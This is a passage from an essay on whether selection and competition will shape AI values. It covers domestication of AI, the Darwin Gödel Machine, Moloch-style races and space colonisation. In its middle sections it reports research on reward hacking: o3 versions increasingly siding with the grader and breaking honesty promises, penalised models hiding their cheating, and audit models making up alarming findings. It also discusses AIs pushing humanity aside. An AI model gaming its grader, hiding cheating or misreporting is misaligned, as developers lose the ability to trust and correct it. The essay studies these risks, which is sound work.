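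Boudry doesn't expect a catastrophe. He argues that computer viruses have been in an arms race with antivirus software for decades without disaster, that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, and that tame AIs could hunt down feral ones. In a footnote, he mentions an exception: early humans drove several species of large animals to extinction. He attributes this to a clever species facing large, less intelligent animals, and argues that feral AIs would face other AIs. His optimism therefore depends on the tame AIs being at least roughly a match for the feral ones, and on their staying tame.

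The two sides also disagree about how to act under uncertainty. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle and want regulation based on the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry answers that excessive caution also kills people, and cites the countries that suspended AstraZeneca's COVID vaccine over blood clots when COVID caused far more of them. He makes some allowance for catastrophic, irreversible risks, which would include AI if Müller and colleagues are right about the stakes. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, raise the more practical problem that the line between breeding and ecosystem is hard to enforce unless regulators can measure when a deployed system has crossed it.

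### Who selects in the Darwin Gödel Machine?

The best test case for that line is the Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system that improves its own code. It keeps an archive of coding agents, which are small programs built around a language model. It picks an agent from the archive, has a language model write a modified version and tests it on benchmarks. Agents that do well go on to produce modified versions of their own. Müller and colleagues see this as moving towards an ecosystem, partly because the agents become better at the skill they use to make their successors.

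Boudry points out that people set the tests. The machine scores its agents on SWE-bench, a collection of software bugs to fix, and on Polyglot, a set of coding challenges. Those scores largely determine which agents have offspring. None of the agents has reproduced outside the experiment.

Boudry is right that this is domestication by his definition. But the benchmarks measure only whether the code works, and no person needs to look at each new agent before it reproduces. It's a bit like breeding greyhounds with an automatic gate that lets only the fastest mate, which would produce fast dogs without showing the breeder whether they bite.

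### Does selection by people hit its target?

The same problem arises in ordinary training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers choose the grader, but its scores determine which behaviour is reinforced. Brennan and colleagues give the example of a sandbox whose scorer checks only whether the agent finished its task. Training then rewards finishing the task in every situation, including those where the sandbox's designers would have wanted the agent to stop.

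Suppose a grader rewards what its designers want on 95 tasks out of 100 and the wrong thing on the other 5. A model that always does what the designers want scores 95, while a model that works out what the grader rewards scores 100, so a developer who keeps the higher scorer picks the wrong model. Even a perfect grader wouldn't fix this completely, because both models would score 100 and the developer couldn't tell which was which.

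Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to distinguish models that care what their developers want from reward-seekers. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, a grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. A model that cares what its developers want should follow the leaders in both cases, while a reward-seeker should follow the grader. The researchers used training documents instead of a simple instruction because a capable model might recognise the instruction as a test.

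They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. An early version broke it 40 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded task completion, and 24 per cent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, which widened the gap from 16 percentage points to 78.

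The same trend appeared in 14 coding tests on trivial matters, such as whether to use double quotation marks. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers. The results changed much less when the documents described conflicts between users and developers and left the grader out, so the model was probably not just becoming more responsive to whatever the documents described.

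Training on outright cheating had a stronger effect. When Højmark and colleagues ran the test on gpt-oss-120b, an open model, its behaviour shifted 33 percentage points towards the grader's supposed preference. A version deliberately trained to cheat on tests shifted 86 points.

This is a problem for the domestication argument, because nobody at OpenAI was trying to breed a model that breaks promises. It also weakens one of Boudry and Friederich's replies about deception. They argue that an AI would hide its selfishness from breeders only if it were already selfish, so the argument for deceptive AIs risks being circular. But a model can learn to please its grader because doing so scores well, without any wish to survive or dominate. However, the o3 results come from unfinished versions of one model, and the similar test on Olmo 3 found no such effect.

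Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research, with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tested Trait Selection Decomposition, their measure of training pressures, on several models and training set-ups. The measure predicts that, with computing power held fixed, more varied training will favour strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

A made-up example shows why variety in training tasks could matter. Suppose a model can pass each kind of task either with a trick that works only on that kind or by predicting what the grader will reward, which works on every kind. Each training step makes every habit that succeeds on its task 1 per cent stronger, and predicting the grader starts out 10,000 times weaker than any of the tricks. If all 1,000 training steps use one kind of task, both habits grow equally and the trick stays 10,000 times stronger. If the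 steps are spread evenly over 100 kinds, each trick grows in only 10 steps, while predicting the grader grows in all 1,000. It gains on each trick by a factor of about 19,000 (1.01⁹⁹⁰) and ends up nearly twice as strong.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with its own toy model. However rare reward-seeking is at the start, enough variety in training can make it dominant, and making it ten times rarer multiplies the variety required by a roughly constant factor. This is a problem for developers because they also rely on varied training to make models useful for many things.

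Developers can punish the cheating they catch, but this is another case of imperfect containment, and the models that Baker and colleagues penalised learned to hide their cheating. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different method, which steers what the model learns from detected cheating into a separate set of parameters and deletes those parameters after training. In small models with simple monitors, this can prevent even cheating that the monitors miss. Animal breeders had no comparable method, so if it works on large models, human choice will shape AIs much more effectively than the history of dogs suggests.

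### When AIs choose their successors

Boudry and Friederich doubt that blind evolution would return even if people lost control. They think natural selection has long been losing influence. Humans and their livestock already account for more than 96 per cent of the mass of all mammals, so people decide how most mammals, by mass, breed. Superintelligences would presumably go further and plan their own development rather than leave it to trial and error.

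They may well be right, but then the comparison with dogs is no longer comforting. Dogs are gentle with people because people chose which dogs to breed. AIs that design their own successors will get successors that suit them, and foresight will make them better at it. The argument of *The Selfish Machine* is about blind selection, so far-sighted AIs could deliberately push humanity aside without contradicting it.

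Even if each AI plans its own actions, the overall outcome may be one that nobody planned. If a rival deliberately gives its successors the locust-like values Carlsmith describes, those successors may take over even though every AI chose with perfect foresight.

AIs have begun to do some of the selecting, though people still set the criteria. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten faults, such as deception and flattery, in other models. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. The criteria for improvement came from public benchmarks, not from the agents.

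Developers also increasingly use AIs to inspect new models before release. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train a better inspector by rewarding it for detecting worrying behaviour, but it learned to make up alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. Rewards based on comparing two investigations of the same model worked better, and including some harmless models kept false alarms rare. With this training, a small model matched a much stronger one. The researchers could check its work because they had planted the hidden behaviours themselves, but nobody will have a list of the faults that one AI passes on to the next.

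## The case that competition removes values that do not help to win

Hendrycks and Boudry disagree about what AIs will be like, but even if every AI did exactly what its owner wanted, the owners would still compete with one another. An owner who spent money on concerts, or on looking after people who can't work, would have less money left for competing than an owner who didn't. Competition could therefore gradually remove whatever people care about that doesn't help them win, even if every competitor regretted losing it.

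### The rats that gave up art

The best-known version of this argument is Scott Alexander's July 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*. Moloch is the biblical god to whom worshippers sacrificed children. Language Log's *Moloch's bargain* explains that Alexander took the name from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. Alexander personifies a bad system as Moloch to emphasize that nobody runs it.

In one of Alexander's stories, a few rats arrive on an empty island with plenty of food. They relax and make art. Within a few generations there are 10,000 rats, which is all the island can feed, and some of each new generation die. Then one sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food. Slightly fewer of its members die, and eventually no rat makes art. Any sect that tried to revive art would die out.

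Another story is about 1,000 fish farms on a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's unfiltered waste costs every farm $1 a month. A filter costs $300 a month, so if every farm uses one, each earns $700. If one farmer switches off his filter, he earns $999 while the others earn $699. The others then do the same, and once all the filters are off, nobody earns anything.

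Alexander blames Moloch in both stories, but Carlsmith objects that the two problems have different solutions. The fish farmers could each pay an inspector $600 a month to fine polluters and still be better off than with no filters. The lake is therefore a negative-sum problem, which clever agents might well solve by bargaining. But the sect of rats that gave up art would gain nothing from a rule that everyone must paint for an hour a day, unless it missed art too.

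Alexander thinks the process is unfinished because several things have slowed it down. Competitors have had spare resources, as on the island in its early days. Governments have enforced rules, and firms have had to please customers. Physical limits also restrict what competitors can sacrifice. An employer who wants human labour has to let people eat and sleep, and somebody has to bring up the next generation of workers. Alexander fears that technology will remove such limits. Optimists reply that competition deserves the credit for most of what has gone right so far.

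### Work with nobody to enjoy it

In a 2004 paper, *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom discussed why people would have music and jokes if selection removes pleasures that take time and energy. Many things that people now enjoy for their own sake probably helped their ancestors to reproduce. Being funny or dancing well is hard to fake, so it showed a possible mate or ally that somebody was healthy and clever. Bostrom worries that this overlap between enjoyment and reproductive success was a lucky coincidence that may not last. Somebody choosing between two AIs can test them directly, without relying on displays such as singing.

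Bostrom describes two ways this competition might end. In one, the fittest kind of life turns out to be endless, repetitive work with no play or affection. In the other, human minds run on computers and begin to outsource their abilities. A mind can hire modules to do its arithmetic and even make its decisions, so it no longer needs to do either itself. Each purchase makes business sense, but the result may be a rich and technologically advanced society with no conscious beings to enjoy it.

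The drudgery scenario requires only that leisure takes time and energy away from winning. People work better after holidays, so a sensible employer grants them, but an AI may not need any. The outsourcing scenario also requires that unconscious modules can do everything a conscious mind can do, using no more resources. Nobody knows whether that's true. Carlsmith suggests thinking of consciousness as a kind of holiday, which an employer under enough pressure would cancel if the work got done without it.

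### The race to the next star

Bostrom and Alexander both drew on a line of thought that the economist Robin Hanson had worked out mathematically for space settlement in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). In the model, colonists live around stars and send out probes, or "seeds", to settle new ones. Nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed stars, so the first seed to land gets the star.

Suppose a colony launches 1,000 seeds and one in 250 survives the journey, so that it founds four new colonies. It needs only one to keep its line going. If it launched fewer seeds sooner, or built fewer but faster ones, its descendants would get ahead of everyone else's. Colonists can keep trading survivors for speed until each colony founds only one more on average. A colony at the front of the wave therefore grows enormously and turns its wealth into seeds, nearly all of which die. Toughness becomes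 so valuable that a million seeds are worth as much as a trillion that are half as tough.

Hanson compares the first wave of colonists to a wildfire that burns quickly through the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. The trunks stand for resources that take too long to exploit. In the model, later waves of colonists with quite different preferences could live on these resources, which offers some hope to slower kinds of life. A wave travelling at 79 per cent of the speed of the first would still reach about half as much space (0.79³ ≈ 0.49). But the model gives no reason to expect the slower colonists to be any kinder, and they would presumably compete with one another for what was left.

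The result assumes that colonists differ in their values or change them over time, that colonies are free to act on those values, and that the wave travels long enough for selection to have an effect. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that the last assumption may fail. Colonists who hop from star to star go through many generations, but probes that fly directly to distant galaxies go through very few, which leaves much less opportunity for selection. Colonies may also not be free to act on their values. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, argued that the character of the colonists depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial period.

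At first, the frontier poses a problem like that of the fish farms. The first colonists might all prefer to go more slowly and waste less, and they could in principle sign a treaty to do so. But the colonists who remain at the front are increasingly those who care most about staying there. After enough generations, they might have no interest in a treaty, because they would have become something like Carlsmith's locusts.

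### Copying the winner's methods

The standard reply to this argument is that agents with good values can use the same strategies as agents with bad values. If ruthless investment wins, people with good values can invest ruthlessly and spend the proceeds on something worthwhile. The idea got its name from *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), a post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

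The name comes from a proof in game theory. Suppose the second player in noughts and crosses had a method that always won. Because an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who made it, the first player could make any opening move, then pretend to be the second player and use the same method. Both players would win, which is impossible, so no such method exists.

Christiano's assumption is that for any strategy an "unaligned" AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has a matching strategy that gains about as much "flexible influence". An AI is unaligned if people don't share its goals, and influence is flexible if its owners can decide later what to use it for. Flexibility matters because people don't yet know what they want in the long run.

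If unaligned AIs hold 1 per cent of the world's resources, the people with the other 99 per cent can divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AIs. Each group should do as well as the AIs on average, so people should end up with about 99 per cent of the influence. This argument is most plausible for gathering resources, because an AI that serves people can make the same investments as one that doesn't, with the returns going to people.

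Copying here means that people could have made an equally good plan from the start. They can't always wait to see what a rival does, because if the AIs' strategy is a surprise attack that kills everybody, nobody will be left to copy it. The assumption that people could have made such a plan is much less plausible where the first to strike wins everything.

Christiano treats the assumption as a default that isn't strictly true but is close enough that the interesting question is where it fails. The most important failure he lists is that people may not know how to make AIs pursue human goals at all. If every very clever AI wanted to make paperclips, building one would be an excellent strategy for people who wanted paperclips but useless to everyone else.

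Wei Dai objected in the comments that people can't steal a strategy too subtle for them to understand, and that an AI which respects its owner's wishes will also respect the owner's mistakes. Christiano replied that the wishes could be more like making money and keeping the owner in control of it than something as specific as starting a car company. That would help a good deal, provided owners could tell whether they were still in control.

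### What 1 per cent a year costs

Even if AIs are perfectly obedient, people who spend money on what they value have less to invest. Suppose two groups start with equal resources and earn the same annual rate of return. One reinvests everything, while the other spends 1 per cent of its resources each year on what it values and reinvests the rest. After n years, the spender's share of the total is 0.99ⁿ/(1 + 0.99ⁿ), whatever the rate of return.

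| Years | Spender's share | Spender's resources | Reinvestor's resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 27% | 2.7 | 7.2 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 131 | about 20,000 |

A large lead only delays this. A group that began with 99 per cent of all resources and used up 1 per cent of its own holdings each year would be down to half of the total after about 457 years.

The spender's share collapses, but the spender also becomes 131 times richer. If nobody can take away what it has, it might be content to be wealthy with a small share of the total. Its position is much worse if the reinvestor can use its 20,000 units to seize the spender's 131. Growth also has to stop eventually, and once no unclaimed resources are left, a group with 0.7 per cent of the total stays at that share for good.

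The spender can avoid this by waiting. If it also reinvests everything for 100 years, it keeps half of the total and has 7.2 units to spend as it likes. If it had spent 1 per cent every year instead, it would have spent 1.7 units in total and had 2.7 left. So it can wait without giving up its values, and may even do more for them that way. The two groups would behave identically until they stopped competing, when each would start spending on what it wanted, such as concert halls.

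People alive now may not want to wait, though. Christiano considers a case in which unaligned AIs hold 1 per cent of resources and devote all of it to the long-run future, while people devote only a tenth of theirs. The AIs' share of long-run influence is then 0.01/(0.01 + 0.099), or about 9 per cent. Christiano calls this a one-time advantage, which is right if people set aside their tenth and leave it alone. If they keep spending from it, their share will keep falling, like the spender's in the table.

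Waiting also makes sense only if the competition ends. An agent that postpones its concerts forever because a rival is always close behind never does anything for music. Competition for space does end, because the expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies away from us, leaving only a limited number within reach. Once those are all claimed, there is nothing more to race for, although the owners may still have to defend what they hold.

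### When burning resources buys speed

An agent can't compete with Carlsmith's locusts by postponing what it values, because the locusts don't want to keep anything for later. An agent that wants paperclips has a reason to save galaxies, since it needs matter to make paperclips from. A rival that values music can copy this strategy and wait to use what it saves. But if locusts gain speed by burning galaxies, a rival that copied them would destroy what it was trying to save.

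How much this matters depends on how large the difference in speed is. Suppose two civilisations start 10 light-years apart and race to settle everything within 10 billion light-years, and that the first to reach a star keeps it. The slower one has a head start of up to 10 light-years towards the stars on its own side. If it is slower by one part in a trillion, it falls behind by only a hundredth of a light-year over the whole distance, and gets 49.96 per cent of the territory. If it is slower by one part in two billion, it falls 5 light-years behind and gets about 31 per cent. If it is 1 per cent slower, it falls 100 million light-years behind, and keeps only a region about 1,000 light-years across, a small part of a single galaxy. (These figures ignore the expansion of space.)

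Simply having good values needn't slow anyone down very much. A probe already has to carry an AI and an enormous store of technical knowledge. An instruction to make happy lives once the race is over would add almost nothing to its weight, so the penalty might be something like one part in a trillion. Refusing to burn galaxies could carry a far larger penalty.

Patient agents wouldn't always refuse to burn galaxies, however. If burning one galaxy secured three that locusts would otherwise take, anybody who cared about happy lives should burn it. The two sides would choose differently only when burning destroys more than it gains, for example when burning a galaxy would gain half a galaxy of territory. Towards the end of the race, when few unclaimed galaxies remain, the locusts would gain very little from extra speed, but they would already have burned much of what they held. We can't estimate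 the overall loss without knowing how much speed burning a galaxy can provide.

### Where locusts would come from

An audience member raised a version of the objection that it is contrived to worry about creatures that love burning galaxies, and Carlsmith conceded that it's a bit of a cheat to pick, out of all possible values, exactly those that good values can't beat. Good values almost certainly can't match every conceivable rival, but they only have to match the rivals they actually face.

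Competition may still produce locusts gradually, though. An agent that wants money in order to do good will sometimes stop earning to do it, and so will fall behind an agent that has come to want money for its own sake. Carlsmith therefore expects some pressure on agents to value the means for their own sake, even if nobody sets out to build a locust. Christiano similarly worries that large organisations might work much better when they pursue something easy to measure, in which case measurable goals would increasingly displace what those organisations were set up to achieve.

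This pressure is weaker if agents can keep their values fixed. Computers are much better at exact copying than animals are. If three copies of a file each have a one-in-a-million chance of an error at a given point, a majority vote among them goes wrong about three times in a trillion. But even if there are no copying errors, experience can change what a mind that learns wants.

### Scruples, dependants and second thoughts

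Good values can be at a disadvantage against more ordinary rivals too. Some of the handicaps Carlsmith lists come from having a conscience, since a rival may be willing to lie, cheat and steal. The most competitive strategy may also involve exploitation or tyranny, and a good agent that copied it would cause the harm it wanted to prevent. Free societies have done well over the past century, but Carlsmith thinks this is too small a sample to show that no harsher system could beat them.

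A reputation for honesty can make up for some of this, but only among agents that need one another's trust. A rival loses little from a bad reputation if it can simply take what it wants or no longer needs its partners.

Having people to protect is another handicap. An AI that only wants paperclips can threaten to release a plague, and AIs that look after humans can't threaten it with anything similar. Christiano notes that machines depend on complicated infrastructure, which could be an equally serious weakness. As an extreme measure, people could go into cold storage until the danger had passed, but most would hate the idea. Enemies could also change what people want instead of killing them. If an AI is supposed to do whatever one person wants, anyone who can persuade that person can control the AI. That person would be safer if they stopped talking to anyone, but they probably wouldn't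 agree to do so.

Competition could affect the values of whole societies. Christiano imagines that people might be easier to convert to a simple creed, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than to a subtle mixture of values. Believers in the simple creed could then spread it by argument in a way that people with subtler values couldn't copy. Advanced AI might make the imbalance worse by searching through enormous numbers of arguments for one that works.

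Threats can favour a small group over a large one. Suppose 99 per cent of agents want one thing and 1 per cent want another, and each group would otherwise get a share of resources that matches its size. The minority might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half of everything, while the majority couldn't improve on its 99 per cent by making the same threat. Whether the minority would gain anything depends on whether others believe it.

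Some agents may also care less than others about what their successors want. Parents who don't mind what values their children have can save the time and effort of teaching them. Similarly, an AI that doesn't mind if its successors want something else can skip the checks and build them faster. This may not benefit the AI's original values in the long run, but it still helps to displace the values of more careful rivals.

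Much the same is true of agents that don't stop to think. Carlsmith gives the example of an agent that would be appalled by the great deal of suffering its strategy causes, but goes ahead because it never thinks about it. One commenter on the talk adds that a race to launch space probes would penalise anyone who wanted to reflect first, or to put safeguards in place everywhere before leaving. The commenter thinks this could destroy about as much value as locusts could, unless people take serious precautions.

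### Attack and defence in space

Even if locusts are fast, they may not be able to take what others already hold. The same commenter puts the chance that defence will have the advantage in space, in most respects, at perhaps 80 per cent, so the expected loss from letting locusts do as they please would be only about 20 per cent of the future's value. Carlsmith often meets people who are confident that defence has the advantage in space, and is surprised that anybody can be so sure.

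The confident view has some support. An attacker has to bring its weapons across enormous distances, while the defender can use all the resources around its own star. Even a defender that expects to lose eventually can use its resources before the attackers arrive. It would have to give up very long-term plans, such as saving energy until the universe is colder and the same energy supports more computation.

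Even a successful defence can use up resources that the defender would rather put to other uses. Suppose Carlsmith's locusts put all their resources into weapons and have a neighbour with equal resources. If one unit of defence stops ten units of attack, the neighbour needs only a tenth of its resources for defence and can use the rest for what it values, but if one unit stops only one, it needs everything it has to survive. The locusts won't agree to a treaty to reduce weapons, because they love building them. And if the neighbour's resources are spread evenly over 100 settlements too far apart to help one another, the locusts can send their entire force against one settlement, which will hold out only if a unit of defence stops 100 units of attack.

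The estimate of 20 per cent seems too optimistic for another reason. Strong defences protect whoever is already there, including locusts. If locusts reach most galaxies first, nobody will be able to take those galaxies from them. An advantage for defence therefore makes conquest less of a worry but the race to settle empty space more important.

There might be no defence against some weapons. The commenter mentions vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which a region of space drops to a lower-energy state and the change spreads outwards, destroying everything it reaches. If an agent could trigger this with very few resources, the only protection would be to police the whole of settled space.

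### What a locust world would contain

A locust world may be less bleak than it sounds, and Carlsmith regrets choosing a word that suggests pests. Creatures that spread between galaxies have to build spaceships and solve new problems, so they would probably be highly intelligent and keep learning. If intelligent agents that can model themselves and reflect on what they're doing are conscious, a locust world would contain a great deal of consciousness.

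Bostrom's outsourcing scenario shows how intelligence could exist without consciousness. The intelligence might be divided among thousands of specialised modules, none of which has a self to reflect on. Humans are both intelligent and conscious, but this shows only that the two can occur together. A member of Carlsmith's audience pointed out that a superintelligence might release a simple self-copying blight in each galaxy instead of filling it with intelligent machines, if that was the most efficient way to consume the galaxy. Carlsmith answered that a blight would struggle against intelligent rivals, which seems right as long as such rivals exist.

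Other good things seem less likely to survive competition. Cooperation helps competitors win, so something like friendship might survive between agents that are useful to each other, but kindness to the weak has no such advantage. Beauty sometimes accompanies good design, as in a gazelle, but Carlsmith doesn't find missiles very beautiful. If two qualities usually occur together and selection favours only one of them, they will tend to occur together less often.

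A locust world might at least be varied, and sameness is often part of what people dislike about a universe full of paperclips. There may be no single best way to compete. Carlsmith gives the example of a shark, which beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land. Hypercompetition might therefore produce something like an ecosystem, in which many strategies coexist and keep changing. Carlsmith suggests that people would feel about such a future roughly as they now feel about nature. This is much less reassuring to people who think mostly about animals being eaten than to people who love rainforests.

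## The case that competition produces innovation and cooperation

The food supply on Alexander's island never grows, so a sect of rats can gain only at the other rats' expense. But if one rat worked out how to farm, the island could feed many more. Optimists about competition think rivals spend much of their effort looking for discoveries like farming, and that competing superintelligences would make a great many. They also argue that competition rewards cooperation and produced many of the values Alexander fears losing.

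### How rivalry finds things out

The economist Friedrich Hayek described competition as a way of discovering what nobody could have known beforehand. Suppose a problem has ten possible solutions, each with an independent one-in-ten chance of working. An organisation that tries only its favourite has a 10 per cent chance of success. If ten rivals each try a different one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. But if all ten try the same one, the chance is still 10 per cent, even though they do ten times the work.

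The gain here comes from variety, which a single rich organisation could have achieved by trying all ten approaches itself. Rivalry helps mainly because organisations get attached to their own ideas, and a competitor doesn't need their permission to try something else.

Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, also describe a Darwinian process in which competition makes inefficient firms shrink and close while productive ones grow. Fear of bankruptcy can make managers work harder too. The economist John Hicks wrote that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life". This effect on effort may not carry over to superintelligences, since an AI that never gets tired has less reason to avoid work.

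The economist Joseph Schumpeter argued that competition can destroy the reward for inventing. If rivals copy an invention immediately, the inventor pays for the research but earns no more than they do. Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that monopolists also have a reason to hold back, because an invention may replace profits they already earn. Suppose an invention would bring its owner 100 a year. A firm that currently earns nothing gains 100 by inventing it, while a monopolist that already earns 60 gains only 40.

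### The upside-down U

To find out how these effects balance, *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) studied 311 firms listed on the London Stock Exchange between 1973 and 1994. It measured innovation by counting patents, giving more weight to those often cited by later patents. It measured competition as 1 minus the average profit margin in an industry, so a score of 1 means competition has driven prices down to cost.

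Aghion and colleagues found that innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell, forming an inverted U. In their preferred equation, the logarithm of expected patents depends on the competition score, c, through the expression 387.46c − 204.55c². Expected patents peak when c is about 0.947, which means a profit margin of a little over 5 per cent. The equation implies that the same industry would produce over a third fewer patents than at the peak if its margin were 10 per cent, and nearly a third fewer if it were 1 per cent.

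Innovation can also change how much competition there is, for example when a successful inventor drives rivals out of business. The researchers therefore looked at policy changes that altered competition for other reasons, such as the privatisations of the Thatcher years and the European single market, and found that the curve had the same shape.

The explanation depends on what firms earn when they are level with each other. Suppose two level firms earn 10 each under mild competition and 2 each under fierce competition, and a firm that gets ahead earns 20 in either case. Fierce competition then raises the gain from getting ahead from 10 to 18. But for a firm that has fallen behind and earns nothing, fierce competition lowers the gain from catching up from 10 to 2, so that firm may give up.

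More competition encourages innovation when competition is mild, because firms that fall behind tend to catch up and most industries contain well-matched rivals, who respond by innovating. If competition is already fierce, one firm soon pulls ahead and the others lose interest in innovating, so more competition reduces innovation.

Later evidence is mixed. Economists have found an inverted U in France, the Netherlands, Switzerland and South Africa. In Spain, more competition went with more innovation, while an American study found the reverse, possibly because the American rivals were less closely matched. One critic argued that the original result came from a badly specified statistical model. Griffith, who co-wrote the 2005 paper, and Van Reenen think the inverted U has held up reasonably well, although the average relationship is more often positive than negative. They also report that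 innovation increased substantially after the US government broke up the telephone monopoly AT&T, but that firms in American cartels innovated less after prosecutors ended the cartels.

If the same economics applied to superintelligences, their rivalry would produce the most innovation when they were closely matched and inventors could keep some of the profit. Both conditions could fail. A superintelligence might copy a rival's invention within hours, which would make Schumpeter's problem much worse, although an AI would still invent things it wanted for its own use. An AI that fell behind might give up or, more dangerously, neglect safety to move faster. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) found that human players who were behind tended to choose fast, unsafe development.

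Patents are also a poor measure of whether innovation is good for people. A patent on a more addictive cigarette counts as much as a patent on a vaccine if later inventors cite both equally often.

### The race to solve Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water flow. For decades mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can "blow up", meaning that its speed in the equations becomes infinite after a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth a million dollars. The contest to solve it in the autumn of 2026 shows how rivalry can help discovery, but also its drawbacks.

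Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic researcher working in a private capacity, had spent about a year on related problems with the help of several companies' AI models. They were extending Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa's method, which applies an outside force to the fluid. By 15 August, according to Live Science, they had used a smooth force to produce blow-up in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity.

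On 1 September OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says the company then set an unreleased model to work on all those still open. Nearly 100 agents produced blow-up in the Euler equations, without any outside force, in about 50 hours. OpenAI moved more agents to Navier–Stokes, and about 10,000 of them found a proof that uses a smooth outside force, 88 hours after the first agents started. Executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

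OpenAI probably wouldn't have spent that money that week without the rumours. But the hurry also made the papers harder to read. Quanta Magazine reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge announced their Euler result 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement, and the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) wrote that events had forced them to release it far earlier than planned. Buckmaster apologised for the state of the papers and would have liked several more weeks to make the AI-generated proofs readable.

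The rivals also duplicated each other's work. In November Buckmaster, Alpöge and Matei Coiculescu released a proof of blow-up in the Euler equations without an outside force, a result OpenAI had already announced in September. A third team had published numerical evidence on the same question in the week of the first announcements, and Tao (2026) called the timing sheer coincidence.

Some of this duplication was useful to mathematics. The official problem allows an outside force, which some mathematicians regarded as a loophole, according to Scientific American. Buckmaster and Alpöge kept working after OpenAI had won, and in November they proved that Navier–Stokes can blow up without an outside force. Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the November proof for the Euler equations as human-readable.

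The dispute over credit was more damaging. Buckmaster said that almost nobody else was using a smooth outside force, which made OpenAI's use of one "a bright red flag", but did not accuse the company of taking the pair's data. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's unpublished work, and that it gave every version of the problem to some of its agents. It considers it unlikely, but possible, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Smithsonian magazine quotes a firmer denial, that Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system.

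Whoever is right, mathematicians who read about this dispute have a reason to keep promising ideas secret, especially from a company that sells research tools and also competes with its customers. If enough mathematicians did so, competition would slow the exchange of ideas that research depends on.

Howlett reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that on 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, protested against what they called a "severe misalignment" between the technology industry and their field. More than 7,000 people signed their declaration within about a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). In one of those responses, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but expects people to work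 together to interpret what AI produces, as they already do with very long human proofs. But the prize goes to whoever proves the theorem, whether or not anybody understands the proof, so understanding is the sort of value that Alexander would expect a race to displace.

This contest was among laboratories and mathematicians, not superintelligences. The AI agents that solved Navier–Stokes cooperated, sending one another 2.7 million messages. OpenAI encouraged different groups of agents to try different approaches and passed the most useful ideas between them, so one company supplied much of the variety that would otherwise come from many rivals. A single superintelligence could presumably do the same, which weakens the argument that the world needs several to keep making discoveries.

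### Lives worth living

Robin Hanson's reply to Alexander defends competition more broadly, crediting it with everything that has ever gone right for life on Earth. Living things have competed for about four billion years, and animals with brains have done so for at least half a billion. Hanson judges that the lives of those animals, and of the hundred billion or so humans so far, were worth living on average, and that competition has therefore not destroyed everything of value despite having had plenty of time to do so.

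Hanson expects competition to keep changing what our descendants want, but doesn't much mind. They might, for example, get so used to communicating by text that they lose interest in sound. Music would become a minority taste, though people would still enjoy other forms of art. Hanson thinks this would be fine, and asks which values Alexander wants to preserve, since nobody expects tastes in clothes to stay the same forever. For the traps that Alexander describes, Hanson recommends testing solutions on a small scale and letting others copy the ones that work. Hanson considers putting a single friendly AI in charge of everything a much bigger gamble.

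The claim about animals is doubtful. A cod can lay millions of eggs, and nearly all the young that hatch die very early. Hanson offers no evidence that such lives are worth living, and plenty of people who have thought about wild animals believe that many aren't. The human record is more encouraging, but it comes from a world in which creatures with feelings did well. If Bostrom is right that this was a lucky coincidence, the record is weak evidence about competition among machines. Approving of what competition has produced is also somewhat circular, because competition shaped our sense of what is worth approving of, just as the last rats on Alexander's island might be content without ever having seen a painting.

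Hanson calls the changes he accepts "modest", but he also predicts that our descendants will eventually value reproduction for its own sake, which is a much larger change than losing interest in music. People can easily accept the next few changes in taste and still worry about where they lead.

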